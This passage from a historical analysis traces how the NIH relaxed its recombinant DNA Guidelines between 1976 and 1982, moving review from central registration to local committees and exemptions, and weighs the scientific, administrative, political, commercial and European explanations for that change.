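NIH could exempt K-12 in general but exclude the uses that concerned it, as the 2002 version of the exemption shows. That version, which may differ in detail from the 1981 text, left out experiments that needed approval from the NIH Director. For exempt laboratory work, NIH recommended but did not require the lightest physical containment, by then called BL1. A local committee could still specify stricter containment for large-scale fermentation if it thought this necessary.

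Because so many scientists used K-12, the exemption removed most recombinant DNA research from the Guidelines. According to a later account from the National Academies, nearly 90 percent of experiments were exempt.

### One experiment under four sets of rules

The biologist who wanted to clone random fragments of mouse DNA in K-12 would have noticed each of these changes except the one in November 1980, which came when most K-12 work was no longer registered with NIH. The table applies to a biologist who used small cultures and a standard plasmid and was not trying to make the bacteria produce a mouse protein.

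| Rules in force | Containment required | Rung of review | What NIH received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | P3 + EK2 | NIH approval, after local review | A memorandum, before the work began |
| December 1978 | Probably lower than P3 + EK2 | Local approval | Details of the experiment, with no general need to wait for a reply |
| January 1980 | P1 + EK1 | Local notification | Nothing |
| July 1981 | None | Exemption | Nothing |

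The 1978 revision of the NIH guidelines lowered the containment requirements for most experiments. It probably lowered them for the biologist too, since mouse DNA had started near the top of the scale, but the exact level is uncertain.

By the spring of 1980, a biologist could work in an ordinary laboratory with an ordinary strain of E. coli K-12, and could start after filing a description with the local committee. If the gene of interest was on a neighboring stretch of DNA, the biologist no longer needed NIH's permission to clone it. From July 1981, the biologist did not have to file anything.

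Each of these revisions moved the experiment down one level of review. It went from the strictest form of review to none in about five years, with most of the change in the last two and a half. Throughout, the experiment involved putting the same fragments into the same species of bacterium by the same method.

The table also shows that the local committee had the power to approve this experiment for only about thirteen months, from the 1978 revision to January 1980. It then received notices for about seventeen months, and after that it had no role under the Guidelines. It is therefore misleading to describe the whole period as a transfer to local committees.

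### What NIH could no longer see

With the memoranda, ORDA could check whether institutions interpreted the Guidelines consistently, look for experiments that broke the rules, and compare the quality of local committees across the country. If one university assigned an experiment to P1 and another assigned the same experiment to P2, ORDA had both documents and could ask why. No local committee could make that comparison, because each saw only its own institution's work. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that abolishing the memorandum had essentially ended central monitoring of recombinant DNA experiments.

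National reviewers had sometimes caught things that applicants left out. One applicant to the RAC did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A member who knew the species told the others, and the RAC turned the application down. A local committee might have done the same, but only if one of its members knew the organism. The RAC continued to review difficult cases after 1980, but only those that the scientist or the local committee recognized as difficult, and an applicant who overlooked a toxin might not realize that the experiment needed national review.

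NIH kept one source of information about ongoing work. The institution, the local committee or the principal investigator had to report significant violations and accidents to NIH's Office of Recombinant DNA Activities (ORDA). The Guidelines did not define "significant", so the people closest to a mistake had to decide whether it was serious enough to report.

By April 1981 there had been three known violations, none of which had threatened health or the environment. NIH had accepted that the first two arose from misunderstandings of the Guidelines and was still investigating the third. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to draw a firm conclusion from so few cases, which could mean that scientists were following the rules or that some violations were going undiscovered or unreported. The memoranda had given NIH a limited way to investigate this, since a laboratory could break the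 rules even when its paperwork was in order.

Before the 1981 exemption, NIH could still have asked a university's committee which K-12 experiments were under way. Afterwards, even the committee might not know, unless the university had chosen to keep its own register. The public also lost a source of information. Local committees had to make their documents available, including meeting minutes, but these would not cover experiments the committees had not been notified about.

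Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, observed that relaxing the Guidelines tended to make the public more suspicious that scientists were concealing dangers, out of self-interest or because of lucrative deals with industry. A register would have let NIH answer questions about who was doing which experiments and where, though it would not have settled whether scientists were concealing dangers.

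How much the missing information mattered depended on the experiment. If K-12 was as harmless as most experts had come to believe, a list of every mouse gene cloned in it would have done little for safety. NIH also still learned something about the research it funded from grant applications. The lack of records is harder to defend for the riskier experiments that dropped off the register in November 1980, because these still needed precautions and NIH could no longer routinely check that local committees were requiring the right ones.

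The end of registration also made it harder for NIH to judge the effect of one small change before making the next. A year without reported problems could mean that the local committees were doing well, or only that nobody had reported problems to ORDA.

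## The proposal to make the rules voluntary and the system adopted in 1982

On April 23, 1981, about ten weeks before NIH exempted most K-12 research, the RAC discussed a proposal by two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice. Baltimore had co-written the 1974 letter that asked scientists to pause their experiments. According to Johnson, the proposal would have lowered physical containment for most experiments and ended all penalties for breaking the rules. It kept the list of prohibited experiments, but without penalties the list would have been largely advisory.

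Until then, NIH had moved experiments to less strict levels of review one class at a time. Scientists still had to meet the Guidelines' requirements for their level or risk losing their funding. Under a voluntary code, they could have skipped review by the local committee as well as by NIH. Many universities would probably have chosen to keep their committees.

### The case for a voluntary code

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, recalled in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that some of the organizers of the Asilomar conference supported the change. One of them, Paul Berg, no longer believed by 1981 that the experiments carried the risks he had once feared, and he thought scientists had more to fear from government intrusion. He also objected that the system took up the time of ORDA's staff, RAC members, local committees and scientists, and that universities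 had added layers of bureaucracy to run it.

Berg saw no reason to treat recombinant DNA research more strictly than research on tumor viruses or disease-causing microbes. Scientists who worked with those organisms followed published advice that classified them by hazard and recommended precautions, and the scientists and their institutions were answerable for negligence. Berg wanted similar advice to replace the RAC and ORDA.

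The comparison with research on dangerous viruses was a good argument against treating recombinant DNA as a special hazard. As Fogleman pointed out, NIH itself questioned whether the dangers were different in kind from those of other research in its December 1981 notice of proposed revisions. But the comparison does not settle how strict the rules should be, because someone who accepted it could also have concluded that the rules for dangerous viruses were too loose.

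Supporters could also point to industry, which already followed the Guidelines without being legally required to. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, written in 1983, found no publicized evidence that companies were breaking them. That is weak evidence, since a company that ignored the rules had no reason to publicize it. But *Biotechnology*, a 1987 survey of local committees by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee with NIH. Some of the others may have taken the precautions without registering.

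### The case for keeping the rules compulsory

Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, a former congressman who now chaired the RAC, wanted to relax the Guidelines further without abolishing the committee or making all the rules voluntary. In Walters's account, they thought the RAC could give scientists expert advice and reassure the public and policymakers.

Reassurance had practical value to scientists because NIH was not the only body that could regulate them. Talbot listed five towns besides Cambridge that had made the Guidelines mandatory: Princeton in New Jersey, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, and Berkeley and Emeryville in California. New York State and Maryland had passed similar laws. If NIH had stopped enforcing its rules, more places might have written their own, leaving scientists with many sets of local rules instead of one national set. Members of Congress had shown that the risk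 was real by introducing bills in 1977.

Penalties also mattered in rare cases. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA techniques in an unauthorized attempt to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassemia, an inherited blood disease. NIH investigated and found that he had broken both the Guidelines and the federal regulations that protect human subjects. Fredrickson imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. Under the Baltimore-Campbell proposal, NIH could still have punished him for breaking the human-subjects regulations, but it would have had no comparable regulations to enforce if an experiment endangered only laboratory workers or the environment.

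Walters thought the link to funding was one reason the system had worked. Most of the money for this research came from the federal government, and scientists knew they could lose it by ignoring the Guidelines.

The K-12 exemption of July 1981 also weakened the case for a voluntary code, although the code's supporters had presumably welcomed it. Berg's complaint about wasted time was most persuasive when the rules covered thousands of routine experiments. Once NIH had exempted most of them, making the rules voluntary would have saved much less work. The experiments still covered were also the ones that scientists understood least or had most reason to worry about.

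### From the working group to the vote

In April, the RAC voted to have a special panel review the Guidelines, without deciding the matter itself. The working group, chaired by the molecular biologist Susan Gottesman, met on June 1 and July 9. It did not agree that the rules should be voluntary, but it suggested removing the detailed rules on who should sit on local committees.

Its suggestion would instead have given institutions more say over who sat on their committees, though they would still have had to send certain experiments to a committee. Since 1978 the rules had required at least two members with no other tie to the institution. By Talbot's account, that requirement was still in force in 1983.

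At the RAC's meeting of September 10 and 11, Baltimore offered a compromise that combined parts of his original proposal with the working group's recommendations. The RAC amended it, and NIH published the result for comment on December 4, 1981. This version would still have made the Guidelines voluntary. It also replaced the prohibitions that Baltimore and Campbell had kept in April with only an admonition to scientists not to clone toxin genes or drug-resistance traits in organisms that did not already have them.

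Gottesman asked NIH to publish an alternative, which appeared on December 7. Her proposal would have kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and would still have required NIH or a local committee to review certain experiments before they began. The public could therefore comment on two drafts, which differed mainly in whether compliance was mandatory.

In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for Gottesman's proposal, which eased the rules but kept them mandatory (Science News, *DNA Rules Eased, but Kept Mandatory*, 1982).

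The margin is surprising, because the RAC had drafted the voluntary version only five months earlier. Johnson did not report the members' reasons. Some may have agreed to publish the September draft only to see how the public would respond. Others may have supported Gottesman's proposal because they cared more about saving time than about whether the rules were voluntary. It left most research free of prior review, so a scientist who worked with K-12 would have noticed little difference between the two drafts. The disagreement concerned a small share of experiments, for which most members evidently preferred a requirement to a recommendation.

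NIH accepted the proposal and published the new Guidelines on April 21, 1982. On June 28, the RAC voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it judged that the 1972 international convention prohibiting the development of such weapons already covered the technique.

### Who reviewed what from April 1982

The new Guidelines organized the rules mainly by who had to review an experiment, using the four categories that had developed piecemeal since 1978. A scientist could start by finding the right category. Talbot described the rules in force in August 1982 as reorganized and simplified compared with those of 1978. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* identified the underlying principle that the amount of oversight should depend on the degree of possible hazard, as the amount of containment did.

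| Who had to review the experiment | Main kinds of experiment | When the scientist could begin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and the local committee | Cloning genes for the most potent toxins; giving microbes drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if it could undermine treatment; deliberate release | After both had approved |
| The local committee alone | Work with disease-causing organisms; work with whole animals or plants; cultures of more than 10 liters | After the committee had approved |
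| Nobody in advance, but the scientist had to notify the local committee | Experiments that fitted none of the other categories | At the same time as giving notice |
| Nobody | Most work in *E. coli* K-12 and a few other familiar hosts, and other exempt experiments | At once |

The biologist's work with mouse DNA could have fallen under any of the four levels of oversight. Cloning the DNA in K-12 was exempt. Using another harmless bacterium that NIH had not exempted required notifying the local committee, and using a bacterium that causes disease required the committee's approval. Releasing an engineered bacterium outdoors required approval from both the committee and NIH.

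In this example the mouse DNA stays the same, and the required review depends on the host and on where the organism will go. The original rules had put much more weight on the source of the DNA. In 1982 the source still mattered if, for example, it was a dangerous virus, but it mattered much less for an ordinary gene.

In 1980 the RAC still judged part of each company's application to grow large cultures, but by 1983 only the local committee had to review such work. NIH had added containment recommendations for large-scale work to the Guidelines but no longer approved each case, so a manufacturer could move from a flask to a fermentation tank with only the approval of a committee it had appointed.

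Japan was much stricter. Companies needed the government's permission for cultures of more than 20 liters. Only six had obtained it, but the government was expected to relax the rule in 1983. Britain kept more central oversight than the United States. Scientists there had to notify a national advisory group before starting work at the second of four containment levels, though they did not need its approval. At the two highest levels, the group had to have a chance to advise, and government inspectors examined the laboratories. In the United States, local committees did virtually all the monitoring of recombinant DNA work, according to *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*.

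Walters wrote that by about 1982 the few remaining traces of oversight had passed to local institutions. This fairly describes ordinary laboratory research but leaves out the few experiments that still needed NIH's approval, which could take much longer to clear. The RAC met only four times a year, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, an account of a symposium held about ten years after Asilomar. Local committees usually met once a month.

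### Changes after 1982

NIH continued to revise the text but kept the four levels. It issued the next revision in August 1982, only four months after adopting the new system.

In February 1984 the RAC added to NIH's work by voting overwhelmingly that its full membership should review any proposal to put recombinant DNA into people. *Watch on human experiments* (1984), a news report, attributed the decision largely to the end of the President's Commission on Bioethics the year before. The commission had studied the genetic engineering of humans and had suggested revising the RAC as one way to oversee it. The vote did not reverse the RAC's earlier decisions, since members could think mouse genes in K-12 needed no review and still want to review every experiment on a patient. But it does show that the procedure for amending the Guidelines could add central review as well as remove it.

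Fredrickson had proposed a similar division of labor in 1982, shortly after he left NIH. He wanted a more broadly based RAC that would spend less time on minor administrative questions and be better equipped for new problems. Delegating routine work to local committees gave the RAC more time for such problems.

NIH issued another edition of the Guidelines in May 1986. It remained the standard reference for eight years, although NIH could amend it. A Federal Register notice (1994) of changes for the RAC to consider that June still cited the 1986 edition as the Guidelines.

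The edition that replaced it, NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), still classified experiments by who had to review them, but it divided the highest level of review in two. Some experiments needed RAC review and approval from both NIH and the local committee. Others needed approval from ORDA and the local committee, but not a full RAC review. NIH could therefore keep an experiment under central control without making the scientist wait for the next RAC meeting.

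The lower levels of oversight also lasted. *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), a guide to the rules for local committees, described one class of research that required scientists to notify the committee when they began and another that was exempt. In a still later edition of the Guidelines, NIH required approval from both its staff office and the local committee for cloning the most potent toxins. The same edition required local approval for experiments that put recombinant DNA into people. The full RAC had been responsible for these experiments when they were added to the Guidelines in 1984, but responsibility eventually passed to local committees, much as it had for the K-12 experiments.

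### How much research the rules still covered

GAO estimated in 1987 that roughly 15 percent of the research the Guidelines had covered in 1976 was still non-exempt. This is close to the National Academies figure of nearly 90 percent exempt, and both imply that the Guidelines no longer applied to the great majority of the research they were written for.

It is less clear which experiments GAO counted as non-exempt. It described them as those that needed a local committee's review and approval before they began, but the Guidelines also covered experiments that only required notice to the committee. GAO may have simplified its description, or it may have left the notice-only experiments out of its 15 percent figure. If it left them out, the rules applied to somewhat more research than the figure suggests, and the figure measures nearly the same thing as the Office of Technology Assessment's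 1981 estimate that about 15 percent of experiments needed local approval.

The field had grown so quickly since 1976 that reviewing 15 percent of experiments could still keep a local committee busy. At a university with many laboratories working on viruses or whole animals, far more than 15 percent might need review, while a department that worked only with K-12 might never send its committee anything. The local committee now made the final decision on nearly all experiments that needed approval.

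## Why central review shrank

By 1982 only a few kinds of recombinant DNA experiment still needed NIH's approval in advance. Participants and historians have given three explanations for the change. Some say the experiments proved less dangerous than scientists had feared. Some say the work of reviewing them became too much for NIH as the field grew. Others stress political causes, saying that scientists, companies and European competitors wanted looser rules and that Congress lost interest in passing stricter ones.

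All of these things happened, but it is hard to judge how much each mattered. The dates help, because NIH loosened its rules in separate steps between December 1978 and July 1981, and an explanation may fit some steps but not others.

### The Falmouth workshop

The scientists who drafted the first rules knew more about genetics than about infectious disease. Fredrickson recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that many molecular biologists had received only "rudimentary instruction" in handling disease-causing microbes. The microbiologist Norman Zinder said much the same in a 1975 interview, which Peterson quotes from Sheldon Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). Zinder's point was that such people might not protect themselves from infection. But people who know little about infection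 can also overrate a danger, and Fredrickson complained that the Guidelines did this with K-12.

The June 1977 workshop at Falmouth brought together old and new information about K-12. According to Talbot, the experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson had claimed only that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

These claims are different because a bacterium that cannot start an epidemic might still harm the person who swallows it, or pass its foreign DNA to a hardier strain. One fear on Peterson's list was that bacteria carrying the gene for an animal protein could provoke the immune system into attacking them along with the body's ordinary *E. coli*, leaving the patient seriously weakened. Fredrickson's later plan to treat K-12 experiments more strictly if the bacteria might make a foreign protein suggests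 that NIH also saw the distinction.

The simpler version spread quickly. Sherwood Gorbach, who edited the workshop's papers, wrote to Fredrickson on July 14, and on July 24 the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". Susan Wright, a historian of science, cites both in her essay on the rise and fall of the controls, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016). The papers appeared in 1978, so the public heard the conclusion well before most scientists could check the evidence for it.

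In February 1977, before Falmouth, the Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* had already made an evolutionary case that the fears were exaggerated. Some supporters of the precautions also changed their minds. The National Library of Medicine gives the example of Roy Curtiss, who attended Asilomar, observed the pause and served on the RAC, then came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for lighter containment.

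The Falmouth consensus came early enough that it could help explain why central review shrank. It preceded the first relaxation by eighteen months and the K-12 exemption by four years. It fits NIH's decisions about K-12 well, but it explains much less well why NIH stopped registering experiments that it considered potentially the most risky in November 1980, because many of them were in other organisms.

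### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), planned to use polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, to test the 1974 letter's warning about tumor viruses. They would put polyoma DNA into weakened bacteria and expose animals to the bacteria. If the animals became infected, the viral DNA must have escaped from the bacteria and entered the animals' cells.

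Interpreting such a test requires knowing how infectious polyoma DNA is on its own. Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, measured this in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979). Bare DNA injected into mice was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than the complete virus. It was still potent, with an average infective dose between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. But animals that ate microgram quantities, about 1,000 times that dose or more, did not become infected.

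That was reassuring about swallowing the DNA, which is how a gut bacterium would normally carry it into the body. But living bacteria might protect the DNA on its way through the gut or make more of it there, so the experiment also needed live bacteria.

European scientists ran a related test through the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading researchers. They applied recombinant molecules containing polyoma DNA to mouse cells in culture. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), an archival study of EMBO's part in the controversy, reports that none of the molecules was as infective as polyoma DNA itself and that most were significantly less infective.

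The American results are more disputed. Grist, an environmental magazine, summarized an article by Wright based on the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH scientists planned the test. The scientists discussed using bacteria likely to thrive in the animals, which would have shown the worst case, but chose weakened ones. One speaker said that known pathogens would take them "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". The transcript also records a remark that the choice was "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist added that even the weakened bacteria caused tumors in some of the animals, yet in 1979 NIH told a press conference that this form of research was "perfectly safe".

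The Grist column is a polemic and reports Wright's research at second hand, but its quotations are specific, and they undermine any claim that the scientists designed the test without regard to its political effect. The test still had some use, because most researchers were using weakened *E. coli*, and a test with weakened bacteria measured the danger of the experiments they were doing. Testing a vigorous pathogen would have answered a broader question, about a kind of experiment for which the Guidelines already had much tighter rules.

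A few infected animals would not prove that cloning had made the virus more dangerous. Scientists already worked with polyoma itself, so one reasonable standard was whether the cloned DNA was more dangerous than the virus. EMBO's results suggest that it was not. But experiments with one mouse virus fell far short of showing that recombinant DNA work was "perfectly safe." They could not settle what would happen with toxin genes, for example, or with bacteria better suited to life outside the laboratory.

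The polyoma experiments also came late. NIH was planning them in 1976, but without an EK3 host the Guidelines required a P4 laboratory. According to NIAID, the first P4 facility for recombinant DNA research opened at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1978. The plaintiff in *Mack v. Califano* had also tried to block the study. It is a good example of what Fredrickson described in the preface to his memoir, where he wrote that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

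### Relaxing the rules before the risk-assessment plan

Talbot wrote that scientific support for the changes to the Guidelines came "in part" from risk-assessment experiments that NIH supported. But NIH relaxed the rules in December 1978 and did not publish its proposed risk-assessment plan until April 1979. After the RAC and the public commented, NIH issued the final plan that September.

| Date | Evidence about the hazard | Action on the Guidelines |
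|---|---|---|
| June 1977 | Falmouth workshop on K-12 | |
| January 1978 | Ascot workshop on viral DNA | |
| December 1978 | | NIH lowers containment and lets local committees approve most experiments |
| March 1979 | Publication of the polyoma measurements in mice and hamsters | |
| September 1979 | Final plan for assessing risks | RAC votes to exempt most K-12 work, which Fredrickson rejects |
| January 1980 | | NIH stops registering most K-12 work |
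| February 1980 | EMBO's committee discusses the results of its polyoma test | |
| April 1980 | NIH workshop on risk assessment | |
| November 1980 | | NIH stops registering most other experiments |
| June 1981 | Final update of the plan | |
| July 1981 | | NIH exempts most K-12 work |

The order of events shows that NIH did not wait for a systematic research program before relaxing its restrictions, and it is hard to credit the program with the early changes. Even by January 1980, the final plan was only four months old, so NIH could have learned little from experiments begun under it.

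In December 1978, NIH's evidence was mostly the judgment of experts working from existing knowledge, with little direct testing of recombinant organisms. Workshops had already taken place at Falmouth and at Ascot, England. At Ascot, virologists compared the cloning of viral DNA with research on the viruses themselves and concluded that cloning was no more dangerous, and in most cases less so. Rowe and Martin had designed their experiment years before the plan, and NIH officials may have known some results before publication.

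They could act on such judgments partly because NIH had begun to shift the burden of proof. In 1976 scientists needed evidence to justify lighter precautions. Cassata and de Chadarevian note that the December 1978 Guidelines suggested moving the burden to those who wanted special precautions. Once NIH saw the question that way, each year without an accident strengthened the case for relaxing the rules, even if nobody had looked very hard for harm.

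By 1983 Talbot could report that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories worldwide with no demonstrated hazard. This is better evidence than anything available in 1978, and it supports the view that most of the early fears were misplaced, but it cannot explain decisions NIH made before the experience accumulated. Fredrickson argued in 1991 that it would be unfair to judge Asilomar by the later absence of accidents, because nobody there could have known about it, and the same caution applies to judging the people who relaxed the rules.

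### The work of central review

The simpler, administrative explanation is that the field outgrew the system NIH had designed, in which its own staff checked each project and each significant change to it.

Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time as NIH Director from 1976 to 1978, although running NIH was already a full-time job. He spent much of that time on politics and rule-writing, so his estimate does not indicate how many experiments NIH reviewed. His early history describes delays but does not give the number of registered projects or of staff members handling them, so it does not show how far behind the staff were.

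Complaints continued after the 1978 revision. Walters recalled in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by the beginning of 1979, Maxine Singer worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that the RAC was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Singer, an NIH biochemist, had herself helped raise the alarm in 1973.

Workload best explains why central review shrank in January 1980. Most experiments with E. coli K-12 now needed the same light precautions, so reviewing each one at NIH would have taken a lot of time and seldom changed anything.

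A shortage of staff is a weaker explanation for the November 1980 change, because NIH had got rid of most of the paperwork by then. If staffing had been the whole problem, NIH would have had reason to keep the remaining, riskier experiments on its register. Instead, NIH argued that it need not repeat decisions already written into the Guidelines, which was an argument about whether central review was useful, not whether NIH could manage it.

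The workload gave NIH a reason to act, but it does not explain why NIH chose to stop reviewing cases. An agency with too many cases can also hire more reviewers or simplify the forms. Stopping review makes sense only if officials already believed that the cases were low-risk or that local committees could handle them.

### The bills in Congress

In early 1977 scientists had reason to expect rules much stricter than NIH's. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas introduced a bill in February, and Representative Richard Ottinger of New York introduced a companion bill in the House. These bills were the first of that year's on recombinant DNA, none of which became law.

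On February 23, leading scientists went to NIH by invitation to read selected passages of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Two weeks later, there was a bitter public forum on genetic engineering at the National Academy of Sciences. According to Fredrickson, the two events ended any indifference the scientists still felt. Since the first event took place at NIH, the agency played some part in the scientists' organizing.

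On April 1 Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, which would have extended the Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country. He then revised it radically. Legislators disagreed, among other things, about whether federal law should stop towns and states from setting stricter rules. More than 100 witnesses appeared before four subcommittees, and scientific organizations lobbied hard. According to Fredrickson, enthusiasm in Congress cooled steadily during 1977 and 1978.

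Opposition extended beyond the scientists directly affected. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that even Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, had condemned one bill, citing the political control of genetics in the Soviet Union and abuses in Nazi Germany. Universities also had an interest in patents. On August 1, 1977, Fornell, a patent administrator at the University of Minnesota, wrote to a government patent lawyer that it was hard to know which bill most deserved their efforts. He preferred to have HEW monitor the research.

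The bills made NIH cautious while Congress was considering them. Walters thought that members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency might have slowed the revision of the Guidelines. After the bills failed, NIH could loosen its rules with less fear that Congress would respond by taking over regulation. The timing fits this explanation, since congressional interest faded before NIH first relaxed the Guidelines.

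This explanation is harder to separate from the one about hazard. The press reported the Falmouth conclusion during the fight over the bills, and a legislator who read that K-12 was harmless had good reason to lose interest. Scientists had an obvious reason to make sure legislators read it. The bills may therefore have failed partly because of the new evidence and partly because scientists used it well.

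### Commercial interest

Companies were in contact with NIH before the first Guidelines appeared. Fredrickson met with private industry on June 2, 1976, three weeks before he issued the rules, according to a meeting summary that Wright cites. Wright also cites a *Washington Post* report from that November on the drug industry's efforts to change the rules, a Commerce Department memorandum from about December 1977 on voluntary compliance, and the minutes of meetings between department officials and drug manufacturers in October 1978 and May 1979.

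The money at stake grew quickly over the same period. In the fall of 1977, Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, written by critics of the research, described molecular biologists giving briefings on Wall Street and a dispute in the Commerce Department over faster patents for the technique. Stanford and the University of California had patent applications pending. That year scientists also reported that bacteria had made somatostatin, a human hormone, from an artificial gene, which gave companies evidence that the method might yield drugs. In a thesis on the controversy, *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, Russell (1984) noted that industry paid for research at universities and formed many new alliances with them. These ties made it harder to treat academic and commercial interests as separate.

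A list of meetings shows that companies had access to officials, but not what they obtained. Their influence is easiest to see in the rules that mattered mainly to them: the voluntary scheme of January 1980, with its procedures for protecting trade secrets, and the later transfer of decisions about large cultures to the companies' own committees. For ordinary K-12 experiments, academic scientists wanted the rules relaxed too and would have asked for this without industry's help.

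### Pressure from Europe

European scientists feared that the Americans would get ahead of them. When the Berg committee called for a pause in 1974, some suspected a "closed shop", in which Americans would go on exploiting their early results while everyone else stopped. Charles Weissmann, a Swiss molecular biologist on EMBO's council, described this suspicion in a 1975 interview without endorsing it.

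EMBO set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which first met in February 1976 at a hotel at Heathrow Airport. The committee recommended that Western European countries other than Britain adopt the forthcoming NIH Guidelines, but treat them as an upper limit on strictness. A few days later Weissmann wrote to DeWitt Stetten at NIH that the limited evidence did not justify tightening the rules further. In April the journalist Nicholas Wade complained of something like a European "veto power" over American policy.

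The pressure became more effective in late 1977. In November EMBO's committee called for much lighter containment, especially with K-12, and asked for a group of virologists to look again at viral DNA. France was drafting similar rules. It had approved an experiment that put fragments of adenovirus, a human respiratory virus, into bacteria in a P3 laboratory, while the same experiment needed P4 in the United States.

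John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, took this message to NIH's public hearing in December. The *New York Times* reported that studies still barred in America were already under way in Europe. Just over a month later, NIH and EMBO held the Ascot workshop, which Tooze organized with Rowe and Martin and which virologists from seven countries attended. NIH put the workshop's recommendations into the December 1978 Guidelines with few changes.

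The best-documented case of outside pressure on a particular rule concerns viral DNA. EMBO asked for a review, helped choose who ran it, and saw the review's conclusions adopted within a year. Cassata and de Chadarevian conclude that EMBO had a fundamental influence on the revision. They also found that EMBO's committee saw risk experiments from the start as a way to reduce restrictions as well as to measure danger.

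Still, the virologists at Ascot may have been right. Organizers who wanted lighter rules could have picked sympathetic experts, but comparing cloned viral DNA with the live virus was sensible, and EMBO's later test with polyoma supported the comparison. The workshop is better evidence of how the subject reached the top of NIH's agenda than of a decision made against the science.

European influence also explains the changes in containment rules better than it explains the delegation of review. EMBO's committee cared mainly about which experiments required expensive laboratories. NIH had stopped registering most K-12 work nearly three weeks before the committee called for a "radical simplification" of the rules in February 1980. EMBO then used American relaxations to argue for looser rules in Europe, just as it had used French ones in Washington.

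While EMBO's committee was pressing for lighter rules, Europe's new molecular biology laboratory in Heidelberg was building a high-containment facility that soon became obsolete as the rules relaxed.

### The dispute over causes

Wright argues that "the exertion of social interests" settled the controversy, not the solution of technical problems. She includes national governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public among these interests. The chapter on 1979 in her 1994 book, *Molecular Politics*, is titled "Dismantling the National Institutes of Health Controls: From Prevention to Crisis Intervention".

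Her approach draws partly on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how power affects the terms in which people discuss a subject. Falmouth shows why this might be useful. Once the question became whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, a reassuring answer seemed to apply to the whole field, although many of the original worries were about something else. The discussion could therefore favor relaxing the rules without anyone falsifying data.

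Walters gave nearly the opposite account. He wrote that the RAC struggled to revise the rules using data from the research itself, and that the early caution was a prudent response to reasonable concerns. He thought the precautions delayed the field by two or three years at most. Fredrickson described the politics at length but treated it mostly as an obstacle to sensible revision. Both men had helped run the system, so they knew it in detail and had some reason to defend it.

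One problem for Wright's account is that many of the interests it cites already existed in 1976. Scientists disliked delays, drug companies wanted changes and Europeans opposed tighter rules, but NIH still issued strict Guidelines. Something must have changed between then and the end of 1978. Expert opinion on K-12 and viral DNA changed, which supports Walters. But the commercial prospects, the competition from France and the mood in Congress changed too, so the timing does not show that he is right.

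The officials' account works well for K-12, where specialists had a definite argument about a familiar organism. It works less well for the end of the remaining registration in November 1980, because NIH could have kept a list of the riskier experiments without contradicting anything the specialists had learned. Explaining that decision also requires considering scientists' wish to be rid of paperwork and officials' growing belief that responsibility belonged with the institutions.

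Russell takes a middle position in his thesis. He argued that because nobody could calculate the risks, decision-makers moved in small steps and looked for satisfactory arrangements instead of the best ones. Scientists were well organized internationally and kept the dominant influence despite the political controversy. This account fits the American sequence well, because the evidence made relaxing the rules defensible and most of the people who judged that evidence wanted to do the experiments.

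### Britain as a comparison

Britain had a different system from the start. The Williams Report of 1976 set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), a national body that considered experiments case by case. Its members included scientists and representatives of laboratory employees and the public. Britain had stricter standards for physical containment than NIH did, and less detailed rules for weakened hosts. The report also left more responsibility to individual laboratories' safety committees than NIH was then willing to give its local committees.

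Purely American explanations cannot account for the general loosening of controls, because Britain relaxed its rules too. Britain had no thirty-month freeze caused by a detailed code that nobody knew how to amend, and neither Congress nor American environmental law governed its laboratories. Walters observed that policies in several industrialized countries seemed to loosen roughly in parallel, and Wright also treats the controls as having fallen in both Britain and the United States.

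Comparing Britain with the United States does not show which of the shared causes mattered more, because scientists in both countries read the same papers on K-12 and faced the same foreign competition. The two countries also influenced each other. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, helped organize Asilomar, sat on EMBO's committee and later devised a new method of estimating risk for GMAG. Russell, who covered some thirty-two countries, found that many others borrowed and modified the British or American rules. Their movement in the same direction is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each country had decided independently.

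The comparison with Britain is most useful for judging the extent of the change. In 1983 Britain's national group still had a larger role in routine laboratory work than NIH did. The two countries had much the same evidence about the hazard, so that evidence alone did not require NIH to give up as much central oversight as it did.

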